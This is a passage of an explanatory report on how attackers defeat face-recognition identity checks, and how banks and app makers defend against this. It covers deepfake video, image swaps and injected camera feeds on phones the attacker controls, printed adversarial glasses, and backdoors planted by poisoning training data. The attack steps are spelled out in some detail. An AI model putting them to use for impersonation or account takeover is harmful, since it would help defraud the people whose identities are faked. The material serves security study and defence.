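The way synthetic video is made can also help it get past a detector. Developers often train the synthesis network against a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real pictures, and they adjust the first until the second misclassifies its output as real. Li and colleagues compared two versions of the same photo-animation method, one trained this way and one not. The videos looked equally good to the eye, but 46% of those from the version trained this way got past one supplier's deepfake detection, compared with 33% from the ordinary version.

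Several detectors together may cover more attacks than one. Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack. Developers can also train a detector on data from several cameras and collections, to find clues that hold across all of them, or adapt a finished detector with examples from new conditions. A supplier can collect examples from a new phone as soon as it goes on sale, but to get examples of a new attack, it has to invent the attack or wait until someone uses it and is noticed.

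## What can an attacker do from a phone under their own control?

Liveness detection can only assess the images it receives. When the check runs on a server, those images come from a phone that may belong to the attacker, who can modify its software, replace the camera's output or alter what the app sends to the company. In 2021, researchers examined more than 80 apps that use server checks and found that each was vulnerable to at least one attack. The companies have since fixed the reported flaws, but a server still cannot directly observe what happens on the phone.

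The attacker can install the company's app on whichever phone is easiest to modify, claim to be the victim and start a face check.

### What the server cannot observe

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, Zhang and colleagues worked out how the leading suppliers' software runs a server check. They read its documentation, tested it and reverse-engineered its code.

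At set-up, the app collects information about the phone, such as whether somebody has modified its operating system, and sends it to the server along with the identity the user claims. The server then chooses a liveness test. It may demand a harder one if the phone looks risky, or refuse to run a face check. The app captures the face and runs a first liveness test on the phone. It uploads one or more images with the test result, often with a checksum (a short code computed from the data, which changes if the data change). The server then checks the result, may run its own liveness test, and compares the face with the template.

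| Stage | What reaches the server | What the server cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | A report on the phone's condition | Whether modified software wrote the report |
| Capture | Nothing yet | Whether the images came from the camera |
| Local liveness test | Nothing yet | Whether the test ran, and with the chosen settings |
| Upload | Images, test result, checksum | Whether these images are the ones that passed |
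| Server decision | Nothing new | Whether the person in the images was at the phone |

Running the whole liveness test on the server would close some of these gaps, but the phone would have to upload more data. Wang, Luo and Lau (2023) explained in their conference talk *The Living Dead* that an app that tests liveness on the phone can upload one to three images instead of a long video, which helps customers with a poor connection. A customer who fails one movement can also repeat just that movement instead of restarting the whole test. Zhang and colleagues add that sending every image to the server raises privacy concerns. Most suppliers therefore use the phone for a first check, and some had left out the server's own liveness test.

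### Four requirements that the apps did not meet

Zhang and colleagues set out four properties that a secure server check needs:

- *Reliable environment*: nobody has tampered with the app's code, data or models, or with the operating system they run on.
- *Camera security*: the images come directly from the physical camera.
- *Reliable liveness*: the images show a live person, and both the phone and the server test for this.
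- *Data consistency*: the images, settings and results stay the same throughout the exchange, and the server verifies this itself.

The properties depend on one another. An attacker who controls the operating system can replace the camera's output, and even a perfect liveness test is useless if the attacker can swap the images after the test.

To find the 2,213 apps with server checks among the 43,422 they had collected, the team searched code and privacy policies for terms about faces and verification. These apps averaged 38 million downloads. The team tested 100 random candidates by hand, triggering a server check in 89 and finding online evidence of a check in another six. The other five used face software for photo effects, so the team filtered out such apps.

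Of the 2,213 apps, 2,108 (95.3%) used a kit from at least one of 14 leading suppliers. A kit is ready-made software that developers build into their own apps. Alibaba's was in 475 of the apps and Webank's in 452, so a flaw in one kit could expose hundreds of apps.

The team then ran apps in a series of modified environments, each with one kind of tampering. An app failed if a user could still complete the face check. If an app detected all the environments, two specialists tried to get around its defences by hand. They found that a custom operating system with altered camera and network functions could evade detection by every app they tested. Most apps took their images through the phone's ordinary camera functions, which such a system can replace. About half of the apps had no mechanism for data consistency.

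Many apps had strong protection against one threat and little against another. A commercial bank's app could block analysis software from attaching to it while it ran, but it did not detect changes to its own files. A government app detected modified operating systems well but checked only weakly whether its own code was genuine.

The team examined at least three apps for each kit. They focused on leading suppliers and well-known apps, so their results can't be used to estimate the share of all server checks that were vulnerable. They also counted an app as vulnerable if an attacker could inject a prepared video, although the video would still have to pass liveness detection, and they did not report how often such attempts would succeed.

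### Four classes of attack

Zhang and colleagues compared 12 popular apps in detail, each using a different supplier's kit. The table shows how many were vulnerable to each class of attack.

| Class | What the attacker does | Apps open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness bypass | Skips the test on the phone and sends the victim's photo | 1 of 12 |
| Swap, or "AB attack" | Passes the test in person, then sends the victim's photo | 8 of 12 |
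| Camera hijacking | Feeds a prepared video of the victim into the app | 12 of 12 |
| Downgrade | Changes the settings so that the phone runs an easier test | 4 of 12 |

An attacker who controls the phone can defeat a face check by swapping images, even when the check's models work. Suppose Bob wants to pass as Alice. He sits in front of his own phone and blinks and turns his head as instructed, so the liveness test correctly reports a live person. Before the app uploads the images, modified software replaces them with a photo of Alice. The server correctly matches the photo to Alice's template and accepts Bob as Alice, even though the liveness test and the match examined different people.

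In most cases, the attacker needed only one photo of the victim and an account identifier such as a phone number. The study's main example of a swap is the insurance app Pingan Jinguanjia, which had a demanding liveness test on the phone but a weak one on the server. However, the study's results table lists the app only under camera hijacking, so the count of eight does not include it.

The liveness bypass worked on the app of USAA, a US financial company. The app asked members to blink, but the server ran no liveness test. Once the researchers had skipped the test on the phone, one photo was enough.

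The payment app Alipay was much better protected. It requested random movements and computed checksums in encrypted code. But its software also contained a mode that ordinary customers never saw, which asked for no movement. The server did not stop phones from using this mode, and switching to it made Alipay vulnerable to swaps and injected video.

ZenGo, a cryptocurrency wallet, encrypted and checked its uploads, which made them difficult to replace. Its server requested pictures from different distances, so the researchers injected a video in which a still photo of the victim grew and shrank.

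These flaws could be worth far more to an attacker than an unreliable deepfake. Once a swap works on an app, it should work for most customers whose photos the attacker can get. Suppose, for illustration, that it succeeds 90% of the time. If each success brings in $1,500 and each attempt costs $20, as in the earlier example, the attacker makes an average profit of $1,330 per attempt, compared with $10 at a 2% success rate. On average, two attempts would recover the fixed cost of $2,000.

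The possible damage depended on what each app allowed after the face check. Customers of the shopping app Taobao could turn on a face login that worked on any device without further proof, so an attacker could take over the whole account. In lending apps, an attacker could register in the victim's name and take out a loan. Some payment apps let users change their payment password with a face check, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker could take all of an Alipay customer's money this way. Several of the apps let people use their accounts to log in to other companies' services. The researchers attacked only their own test accounts, on their own devices, so they inferred these consequences without observing any thefts.

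### A repair that took three rounds

WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, used a face check for sensitive operations such as linking a bank card. The app tested liveness on the phone by requesting movements and showing coloured flashes. The server's own test was weak, so the researchers could pass the phone's test themselves and then upload the victim's picture. WeChat computed a checksum for each image, but the researchers could make the app compute valid ones for their replacement images.

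After the researchers reported the flaw, WeChat began uploading a video of the liveness test and checking that it showed the same face as the images. But the server didn't check whether the video showed a live person. The researchers generated a video from one photo of the victim, so both the video and the images showed the victim's face.

WeChat then added a server-side test that used random coloured flashes. The researchers found that they could change the settings to make the sequence predictable, then prepare images with matching colours. Suppose a server chooses five flashes at random from four colours. A recording made for one sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance, or (1/4)⁵, of matching the sequence the server requests, but it always matches if the attacker can choose that sequence.

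In the third repair, WeChat strengthened the server's liveness test again, stopped phones from making the test's flashes less random, and looked for unusual requests. The researchers found their attacks very hard to carry out after that, though they thought altered camera hardware and a good enough video could still work in theory. Each earlier repair had closed one gap and left another. A face match doesn't show that a person is live, and a liveness test based on random flashes works only if the flashes stay random.

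The final version also cost more to run, because the server had to use its liveness models on a very large number of requests. Zhang and colleagues found the first flaw in May 2021, and the repairs recorded in China's national vulnerability database continued until at least September 2022. By the time their study was published in 2023, the companies had fixed all the flaws it described. Most had added stronger checks on the phone and the data, filtered out suspicious requests, and required another proof of identity for sensitive operations, but few had moved the whole process into protected hardware.

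### Flaws that need no deepfake

In *Living a Lie* (2024), Wang, Luo and Lau independently found similar problems when they analysed 18 mobile face-recognition libraries. More than half had security flaws, mostly connected with liveness detection, that an attacker could exploit without synthetic media. Their earlier talk put the number at 11 of the 18.

Zhang and colleagues' figure is similar if injected video is excluded, with eight of their 12 apps (67%) open to a bypass, swap or downgrade. The two teams probably examined some of the same suppliers' software, so the second study is only partly independent. But the similarity suggests that the flaws were common in the design of these products rather than a result of one team's choice of apps.

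Wang and colleagues also scanned 18,096 apps and found 802 that contained kits they recognised, with more than 100 million downloads in total. About 40% of those apps, or roughly 320, were affected. The team appears to have inferred this from the kits the apps contained, so the count may include apps whose developers added their own protections.

One common mistake was to protect the result of the liveness test but not the image it described. Some kits encrypted only the result, so an attacker could keep the encrypted "pass" and replace the image.

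A better design ties the result and the image together with a *message authentication code*, a short code that can be computed only with a secret key:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(n, r, x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $r$ the result of the liveness test, $n$ a random number that the server sends for this check, and $k$ the secret key. The phone sends $x$, $r$ and the code $t$, and the server recomputes the code. If an attacker replaces the image with $x'$, the code no longer matches. The attacker also cannot reuse an old image with its old code, because the server has chosen a new $n$.

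Authenticating each image with a code works only if the attacker can't get codes for false images. If the key that generates the codes is in an app on the attacker's phone, they may be able to extract it. They may not need to if the app will compute a code for any image they supply, as WeChat's app did with its checksums.

It can also be unclear who should fix such a flaw. In one case, a supplier's kit returned an encrypted result along with ordinary images. Developers were supposed to send the encrypted result to the supplier for verification, but an intermediary that connected financial apps to a bank used the kit insecurely. Wang and colleagues blamed both companies, because the supplier had left the insecure option available and its design was also flawed. A bank's face check can therefore be insecure even if the liveness test it bought is sound.

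### Injection on recent Android phones and iPhones

If an attacker replaces the camera's output with false video before it reaches the app, the local test and the server receive the same images, and every checksum matches. Better protection of the upload therefore doesn't stop this kind of injection attack.

Promon's *The State of Facial Recognition Security* (2025) describes three places where an attacker can interfere with the images an app receives from the camera. The first type of attack changes the functions inside the app that receive those images. Promon, which sells software for protecting apps, considers these attacks the most common and the easiest for an app to detect. The second type changes a part of the operating system that handles the camera and that an app cannot inspect. The third type replaces the camera hardware, which is the most complicated method and the hardest for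 an app to notice. Promon analysed working software for the first two types but relied on other people's research for the hardware attacks.

Modifying an app as it runs usually requires a *rooted* Android phone or a *jailbroken* iPhone, meaning a phone with the operating system's restrictions removed. On Android, an attacker can also do it without rooting the phone, for example by running the target app inside another app. Checking whether a phone is rooted is therefore useful but won't catch every attack.

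In an exercise, staff at the liveness supplier iProov passed the liveness test in a financial app under a false identity, using a photo-based face swap and a substitute camera feed on a genuine, unrooted Android phone. iProov (2025) announced that MITRE had published the exercise in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An unofficial copy of the catalogue at PromptRiskDB dates the exercise to October 2024, and SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that it took place in a test environment.

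iProov calls the publication independent validation, but its own staff carried out the attack, and it sells a competing product. Its announcement gives neither the name of the app nor the number of attempts. The exercise is good evidence that such an attack is possible on an unrooted phone and poor evidence of how often it works.

A broader review, the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), suggests that many attempts fail. The researchers evaluated eight injection products for Android, iOS and Windows. Half needed a rooted or jailbroken device. Most struggled to keep the video in sync with random instructions, and the researchers judged that most would not reliably defeat modern checks that use such instructions and test whether the app is intact. Several could sometimes get past a face check in a web browser, but they generally failed against checks built into an app. The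 researchers did not try them against every commercial face check, and eight injection products may not represent the whole market.

Evidence about iPhones is more disputed. In *What the Media Gets Wrong About Deepfakes and iPhone Injection Attacks*, the identity company Daon objects to headlines about an attack that inserts deepfakes into iPhones, because the demonstration required a jailbroken phone. It concedes that injection can also succeed through other routes on phones that aren't jailbroken. A jailbreak is also less of an obstacle when the attacker owns the phone, because there is no need to break into a victim's iPhone. The attacker still needs a model and software version that can be jailbroken, and the app may detect the jailbreak.

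Zhang and colleagues also concluded that server checks on iPhones had the same basic weakness as those on Android. The apps they knew of did not use the iPhone's depth camera for these checks.

### Why injected video does not defeat Face ID

Injecting fake video into a banking app has no effect on an on-device check such as Face ID, because the app never receives the face images. An attacker would have to spoof the phone's depth and infrared sensors or break the protected path from them to the matching hardware.

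The objection holds for approving a login or payment on a phone the customer has already registered, though even there it depends on how the app uses the result of the face match. The app can accept a yes or no from the phone, or it can require a cryptographic operation that the protected hardware performs only after the face matches. Promon warns that an attacker who controls the phone's software can change a "no" to a "yes", but can't produce the cryptographic answer that way.

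With the stronger method, the phone creates a pair of keys when the customer registers. The private key stays in protected hardware, and the bank stores the matching public key. At login, the bank sends a random number. If the face matches, the phone signs the number with the private key, and the bank verifies the signature with the public key. An attacker with a deepfake and a modified phone doesn't have the customer's private key, so the bank rejects the login.

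Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach where it is suitable, but a bank can't use it to open an account. Its strength also depends on how the bank registered the phone. If a customer can register a new phone by passing a server check, an attacker may inject false video into that check, enrol their own face on the new phone, and then pass every on-device check without faking anything else.

Phones also vary in how well they resist a false face. The consumer group Which? has used printed photos to fool the face unlock on 133 of the 208 phones (64%) it has tested since October 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers*. An attacker would need the victim's phone to exploit this weakness, but a bank can't assume that every on-device check is as strong as Face ID.

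### What a phone can prove to a server

A company that needs a server check can ask the phone for *device attestation*, a signed report about the phone's condition. The report can give the server evidence that the phone is a recognised model, that its operating system is unmodified and that the company's app is genuine. If a key in protected hardware signs the report, the report is harder to forge than information the app collects itself.

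Attestation does not verify who is holding the phone or what is in front of the camera. An attacker can film a mask with a genuine phone, and the phone's attestation report may not show that someone has altered the camera hardware. iProov's exercise also used a genuine, unrooted phone, which would have passed a check for rooting alone. A broader report might have shown the substitute camera feed, depending on what it covered. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people manipulated or bypassed attestation services, and they attribute this to parts of those services running outside protected hardware.

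In *signed capture*, the camera or protected hardware next to it signs each picture, preferably together with a random number from the server. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the picture since it was signed and, if the random number was included, that the picture belongs to the current check. The path from the sensor to the point of signing still needs protection, because the hardware would also sign a false picture inserted along that path.

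Signed capture would force most attackers to show their deepfake to a real camera, where liveness tests can detect moiré patterns, a flat screen and other physical clues. This would be an improvement, but in 2023 Zhang and colleagues found that most phones did not support cameras with this kind of protection. Face ID signs its data for use inside the phone, so it does not give a bank's server a signed picture.

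Server-side consistency checks need no special camera. The server can confirm that the video and still images show the same face, that the person responded to the latest instructions, and that the picture size is one the phone's camera can produce. It can also look for delays and for flaws that compression makes more visible. These checks can expose a careless attack, but an attacker who makes every part of the fake consistent may pass them all, which is how WeChat's first repair failed.

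Some checks are also designed to detect other kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues found kits that collected movement-sensor data to detect an *emulator*, software that imitates a phone on a computer, but an attacker with a real phone has real sensor data. Other kits used a second liveness test on the server to look for signs of a photographed print, but those signs are absent when an attacker sends the victim's original image file.

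The server can also check the account's history. A request from a phone the customer has never used is suspicious even if the face looks genuine, as are requests from two distant places within minutes. The company can then ask for another proof before accepting the request. This helps at login and recovery but not at onboarding, and an honest customer's new phone looks much like an attacker's.

Old phones and web browsers may not support attestation or signed capture. If the company accepts face checks from them on the same terms, an attacker can use one. If it refuses, it shuts out honest customers who own nothing better, unless it gives them another way to prove who they are, such as visiting a branch.

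## Can a printed pattern make the network take one person for another?

Even if a server could verify that every picture came from a real camera, an attacker would still control what is in front of the camera. The attacker can appear in person, rather than show a copy of the victim's face, and wear a pattern that a computer has designed to push their own embedding towards the victim's. A picture altered by optimisation in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers have made such patterns work on printed glasses, but their best-documented results come from tests without liveness detection, on networks whose inner workings they knew.

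### Why small changes add up

A face-recognition network receives thousands of numbers. ArcFace's crop of 112 by 112 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 37,632. At each step the network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose every weight in one such sum is +1 or −1, and someone changes each input by 0.01. If they choose the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 1.9. If they raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, the sum moves by 376, or 194 times as far.

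A real network is more complicated than one sum, and researchers have disagreed about what causes adversarial examples. Some saw them as rare blind spots that any finite training set leaves behind, while others thought they came from small changes adding up, as in this example. In either case, training arranges the embeddings of ordinary photographs but does little to control where the network places a picture that nobody would normally take.

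In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested a network that recognized 2,622 celebrities. When they could alter any pixel on the face, they made the network identify one person as another, chosen at random, in every attempt. The average pixel changed by only 1.7 units, probably too little for a person to notice. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, more than 13 times as much, so such small changes would not survive printing.

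A wearable pattern needs bolder changes in a smaller area. Sharif and colleagues' frames covered about 6.5% of the picture, or some 3,300 pixels, but the attacker could give each pixel any printable colour. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* that networks rely on a small subset of features to tell two people apart, so changing part of a face may be enough.

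### The attacker's problem

For a one-to-one face check, the attacker looks for the pattern

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \; \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\, s\big(f(\tau(x \oplus p)),\, v\big) \Big]$$

The pattern $p^{*}$ is the one that brings the attacker closest to the victim on average. $X$ is a set of $|X|$ photos of the attacker, and $x \oplus p$ is a photo with the pattern $p$ pasted over the permitted area, such as glasses frames. $\tau$ is a random change in pose, light or printed colour, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ is the average over such changes. As before, $f$ is the network and $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings. The embedding $v$ comes from a photo of the victim, since the attacker rarely has the template.

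To find the pattern, a computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the similarity, adjusts all the colours to increase it, and repeats. Sharif and colleagues also moved the frames slightly in each round, so that the pattern would still work if the glasses slipped. They penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera tends to lose.

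The attacker only has to bring their embedding within the threshold of the owner's template. The stranger in the first toy example scored 0.48 against that template, an angle of about 61 degrees. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to about 46 degrees, so a pattern would need to turn the stranger's embedding by about 16 degrees. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would make that 24 degrees. A stricter threshold therefore helps more against a worn pattern than against a good copy of the owner's face, whose embedding is already close to the template.

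*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes both this kind of impersonation and *dodging*, in which people only try to avoid being recognised as themselves. Dodging is usually easier because the pattern can move the embedding in any direction away from the person's usual one. But dodging alone can't open a victim's account, because a face check rejects someone who resembles nobody in particular. It might help a known fraudster avoid being found in a search for repeat applicants, though the fraudster would still have to match the photo on the document.

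### Glasses from an inkjet printer

Sharif and colleagues printed their patterns on glossy paper, at about 22 cents each, and attached them to real glasses, which three of the researchers wore. The team tested two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, and both groups included the three wearers. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The team took 30 to 50 pictures of each wearer per session.

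Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of pictures. Impersonation was much less even:

| People the network knew | Wearer | Target | Target ranked first | Target also above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | Woman, 24 | Man, 24 | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | Man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
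| 143 | Man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

In two of the successful attacks, the network mistook a white man for a white woman and a South Asian woman for a Middle Eastern man. A threshold reduced the success rate in four of the six pairings, including two in which it stopped the attack entirely.

However, these thresholds were lenient for a bank. The larger network's threshold admitted 0.4% of ordinary impostors, 40 times the 1-in-10,000 rate used in earlier examples. A threshold strict enough to stop them all would have accepted only 41% of genuine attempts.

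The networks also had an easier task than a bank's face check. They matched each picture to someone on a short, fixed list, so the attacker mainly had to make the target the best match. A bank compares the picture with one template and can reject it outright. The experiment also didn't include a liveness test. It shows that a printed pattern can work, but six pairings among three wearers give a poor estimate of how often it would work on customers.

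Later experiments found the same weakness in networks that compare embeddings rather than choose from a short list of known people. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a physical attack on ArcFace, and another in which researchers projected a pattern of light onto the attacker's face. They tested the light attack on FaceNet, SphereFace and one commercial system, with 50 people, and found all three vulnerable.

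### What happened to RealAI's 20 phones

The best-known demonstration on commercial products came from RealAI, a Chinese company with roots at Tsinghua University. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reported that RealAI's testers unlocked all 19 Android phones in the test within 15 minutes but failed with the only iPhone, an iPhone 11. The Android phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before.

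RealAI used a photo of the phone's owner to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes, then printed it and stuck it to a pair of glasses frames. The company said the method also got past face checks in some government and financial apps, and that a tester had opened a bank account online as somebody else. That would be more serious than unlocking a phone, but Kang doesn't name the bank or the apps, or describe their liveness tests.

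The account also omits the number of attempts, the number of wearers and the lighting. More importantly, it doesn't mention any comparison with a plain photo of the owner. Ordinary printed photos fooled most of the phones in later Which? tests reported by Biometric Update. Those were different phones, but the result suggests that some of RealAI's 19 might have unlocked without an optimised pattern.

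The iPhone's resistance is consistent with how Face ID works. Its depth sensor measures the wearer's features, which differ from the owner's, although it won't detect a flat picture because the wearer has a real face. The infrared camera may also fail to pick up a pattern designed in visible colours. One iPhone is too small a sample to show which of these mattered.

### Finding a pattern with and without the network

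An attacker who fully knows the network needs little computing to find a pattern. Sharif and colleagues needed up to 4.4 hours on a laptop for each one, and a modern computer would be faster. Obtaining the network is harder. A bank can keep its own on a server, but an attacker can try to copy one that runs inside an app. Deng and Chen (2022) collected 245 networks, for faces and other tasks, from 62,583 Android apps. Existing attack methods worked directly on only 16 of them (6.53%). The researchers' own approach worked on 116 (47.35%), partly because they trained substitutes for networks they couldn't inspect.

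An attacker without the bank's network can design the pattern on such a substitute and hope it transfers to the real one. This can work because networks trained on similar faces for the same task tend to use similar features. The attacker makes no attempts on the real service until the pattern is ready. *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (2021) reported an average success rate of 66.6% across ten apps. That test was not specific to faces, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker could impersonate a chosen person. For face recognition, Chen and colleagues point out that differences between the substitute and the target network limit how well a pattern transfers.

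An attacker can also use a query attack, in which a computer submits a picture, reads the similarity score, changes the picture and tries again, keeping the changes that raise the score. Sharif and colleagues did this with digital pictures of glasses on Face++, a commercial service, which they had trained to recognise ten people. They ran three trials on each of four pairs of people, and all of them succeeded. The average number of queries needed ranged from 25 to 134 depending on the pair, far below the 50,000 free queries the service allowed each month.

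*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that works under much stricter conditions. It impersonated more than 92% of its targets on Amazon's Rekognition service, with 100 queries for each, when a match required a confidence score of 99, the setting recommended for law enforcement. The test used a standard collection of photographs, so it does not show whether anyone could wear a pattern that works as well in front of a camera.

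| Attacker's access | Cost reported | Success reported | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | Up to 4.4 hours and $0.22 per pattern | 16–100% of pictures, 0–100% with a threshold | Obtaining the network |
| A substitute network | Computing time, but few or no queries | 67% on average in ten apps, not specific to faces | Differences between the networks |
| Scores from Face++ | 25–134 queries per pair on average | All four pairs, digital only | Limits on queries |
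| Scores from Amazon | 100 queries per target | Over 92%, digital only | Limits on queries |

A bank can make query attacks harder by returning only a yes or no and locking the account after a few failures. Paik and Hwang treat 5 to 30 attempts as a typical limit, fewer than most of these searches needed. But the limit would not affect an attacker who runs the search on a service from the bank's supplier, as with master faces, and shows the bank only the finished picture.

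### Practical limits

Chen and colleagues stress that an attacker has to compute a new pattern for every combination of wearer and victim. This work adds to the cost of each attempt, *c*, in the profit formula, rather than to the fixed cost, *F*, which an attacker can spread over many accounts. Their method avoids the repetition by planting a pattern when someone enrols, which makes it a kind of back door. Their reported success rate of up to 100% therefore doesn't apply to a pattern worn only at login.

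Other researchers are also sceptical of the earlier methods. According to the slides for *UniID* (2024), adversarial glasses, hats and make-up are easy to detect and work only once. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that such attacks often use suspicious-looking patterns, fail when the surroundings change, or have limited success in practice. Both teams were proposing rival attacks and so had a reason to stress the older ones' weaknesses, but Sharif and colleagues' uneven results support their criticisms. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, say that the real threat from the many published methods is hard to assess.

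The attacker must also pass liveness detection. Wearing a pattern has an advantage over holding up a photo, because the attacker can blink on request and has a pulse. But the printed pattern still has the texture of a print, and a large turn of the head may show it at an angle it wasn't designed for. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025), attacks that work on a recognition network alone become less practical in a complete system, because the liveness model catches many of them.

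An attacker must pass both face matching and liveness detection, so the two success rates multiply. With a threshold, the six printed impersonations succeeded in 54% of pictures on average. If liveness detection missed 2% of such attempts, as in the earlier example, about 1.1% would succeed. At $1,500 per success and $20 per attempt, the attacker would lose about $4 each time, not counting the cost of computing. The true miss rate could be higher than 2%, since most of what the camera captures is a real face.

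Limiting the number of attempts gives less protection once a pattern works fairly often. If a pattern works 16% of the time, five independent tries would give a 58% chance of at least one success, though tries with the same face are rarely independent. The limit is more useful for stopping an attacker from using the bank's responses to improve the pattern.

Recent research aims to get past recognition and liveness detection together. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes two earlier methods. One 3D-prints a patterned surface that is worn on the face and can evade both checks, and the other projects a pattern as light. The paper notes that physical attacks often need special fabrication, equipment or separate optimisation for each identity.

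*Ghost Attack* (2026) uses Pepper's ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion, to make a reflection of the target's face appear between the camera and the attacker. The camera records a mixture of the two people's features, and the attacker wears nothing on the face. The paper reports that a set-up built from consumer electronics had a high success rate against five open-source recognition models, and that it also evaded liveness detection and software that looks for blended faces. This is a stronger physical result than glasses that fool recognition alone, but the recognition tests used open-source models, not a bank's complete system. Kim and colleagues tested a current commercial service, but only with photographs. Neither experiment tested a person using a physical pattern against a current commercial face check that included liveness detection.

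### Patterns without a printer

In an injection attack, the attacker can add the pattern to a digital picture and feed it into the app, so ink, glare and slipping glasses no longer matter. In Sharif and colleagues' tests, digital versions of the glasses succeeded in every attempted impersonation against the two networks, while the printed versions succeeded in 68% of pictures on average when no threshold was applied. The pattern still has to work after cropping, resizing and compression, but the attacker can include those changes in the optimisation.

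However, someone who can inject pictures may have little use for such a pattern. The swaps described in *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* needed only a photo of the victim, which the network should match anyway. A pattern becomes useful if the photo or deepfake matches but fails the liveness test, because the attacker could optimise small changes that make the liveness model accept the picture without spoiling the match. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-Spoofing Models* proposes a method for attacking both models at once without access to either.

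### Training against the attack

Engineers can try to remove the weakness from the network itself through robust training. For each training picture, they search for the most damaging pattern, then adjust the network so that it still matches the altered picture to the right person. If each search has ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

Sharif and colleagues cite work in which an early defence, training on adversarial examples, only slightly increased the change an attacker needed to fool the network. Researchers had tested other defences on simple tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, or on networks below the standard of the time. Sharif and colleagues suggested judging faces by recognisable attributes instead of pixel values, but did not test this.

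Later forms of robust training have protected image classifiers better than most other defences, but they usually reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. In a face check, lower accuracy would mean more rejected customers or more false matches. The protection also applies mainly to the kinds of change used in training. A network trained to ignore faint changes across the whole face may still fail when someone wears frames with bold colours.

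This matters most against an *adaptive* attacker, who knows about the defence and accounts for it when optimising the pattern. RealAI recommended adding a module that detects adversarial examples, but an attacker could look for a pattern that also fools the module, as the newer methods do with liveness detection. Robust training is harder to get around this way because it changes how the network responds to the pattern, but the attacker can still search for a kind of change that the training left out. A bank can also ask customers to take off their glasses. This costs far less and rules out printed frames, but not projected light or a reflection.

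## Can the model or the stored face records be corrupted or stolen?

A printed pattern exploits accidental weaknesses from training, but an attacker who can access the network before a bank installs it can create one deliberately. A model with this kind of weakness, called a back door, works normally until it receives a trigger that the attacker knows. The attacker can plant a back door through data poisoning (adding false samples to the training data) or by editing the finished model. Other attacks shift, replace or steal customers' templates without changing the model.

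All of these attacks have worked in experiments, but the most successful ones need access that an outsider rarely has, such as control over training or administrator rights.

### An insider with 57 pictures

In a 2017 experiment, Chen and colleagues imagined an insider on the team that collects training pictures for a face-recognition system. The insider knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data, and can only add a few mislabelled pictures. The researchers used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, setting some aside for testing and for making the mislabelled pictures. They trained the network to name the person in each picture, and counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target's name a probability above 85%.

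In the simplest version, the trigger was one photo of a face. The team made five copies with slightly different random noise and labelled them with the target's name. In all ten runs, the network trained on these copies identified the original photo and all 20 new noisy copies as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without the false samples. The noise changed each colour value by at most 5 out of 255, far less than a new photo of the same face would, so the perfect score applies to someone who can show the network almost the same picture again.

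A pattern is more flexible because it can turn pictures of many different people into triggers. The team blended it into a picture with the formula

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $k$ the pattern and $\alpha$ the strength of the blend. If a pixel has the value 100 in the face and 200 in the pattern, it becomes 120 at α = 0.2 and only 102 at α = 0.02. The insider can use a faint pattern in training, where somebody might look at the pictures, and a stronger one during the attack. With a cartoon blended into 115 training pictures at 0.02, attacks at 0.2 succeeded 83% of the time.

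For glasses, the team applied the formula only to the pixels that the glasses covered. After training on 57 pictures with faint purple sunglasses, the network accepted more than 90% of pictures in which the sunglasses appeared at full strength. Faint black frames worked far less well, and large ones succeeded only 7% of the time with 57 training pictures, perhaps because they covered less of the face than the sunglasses did. With 577 training pictures, every glasses pattern succeeded more than 90% of the time.

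The 57 pictures make up about 0.01% of the collection, but they are all labeled with one person's name. Each person had about 470 pictures on average, so more than a tenth of the target's pictures would be false. Someone who checked 20 of them at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing a false one. The glasses might be too faint to notice, but the face would be someone else's.

Chen and colleagues tried other defences. Counting the pictures of each person didn't help, because the counts were already uneven. Discarding the 5% of pictures that differed most from the average picture removed none of the false ones. Starting from a network trained on clean data made some attacks harder, and the attack using faint sunglasses then needed 577 pictures to succeed 85% of the time. But an attack using a random pattern needed only 11 pictures to succeed almost every time.

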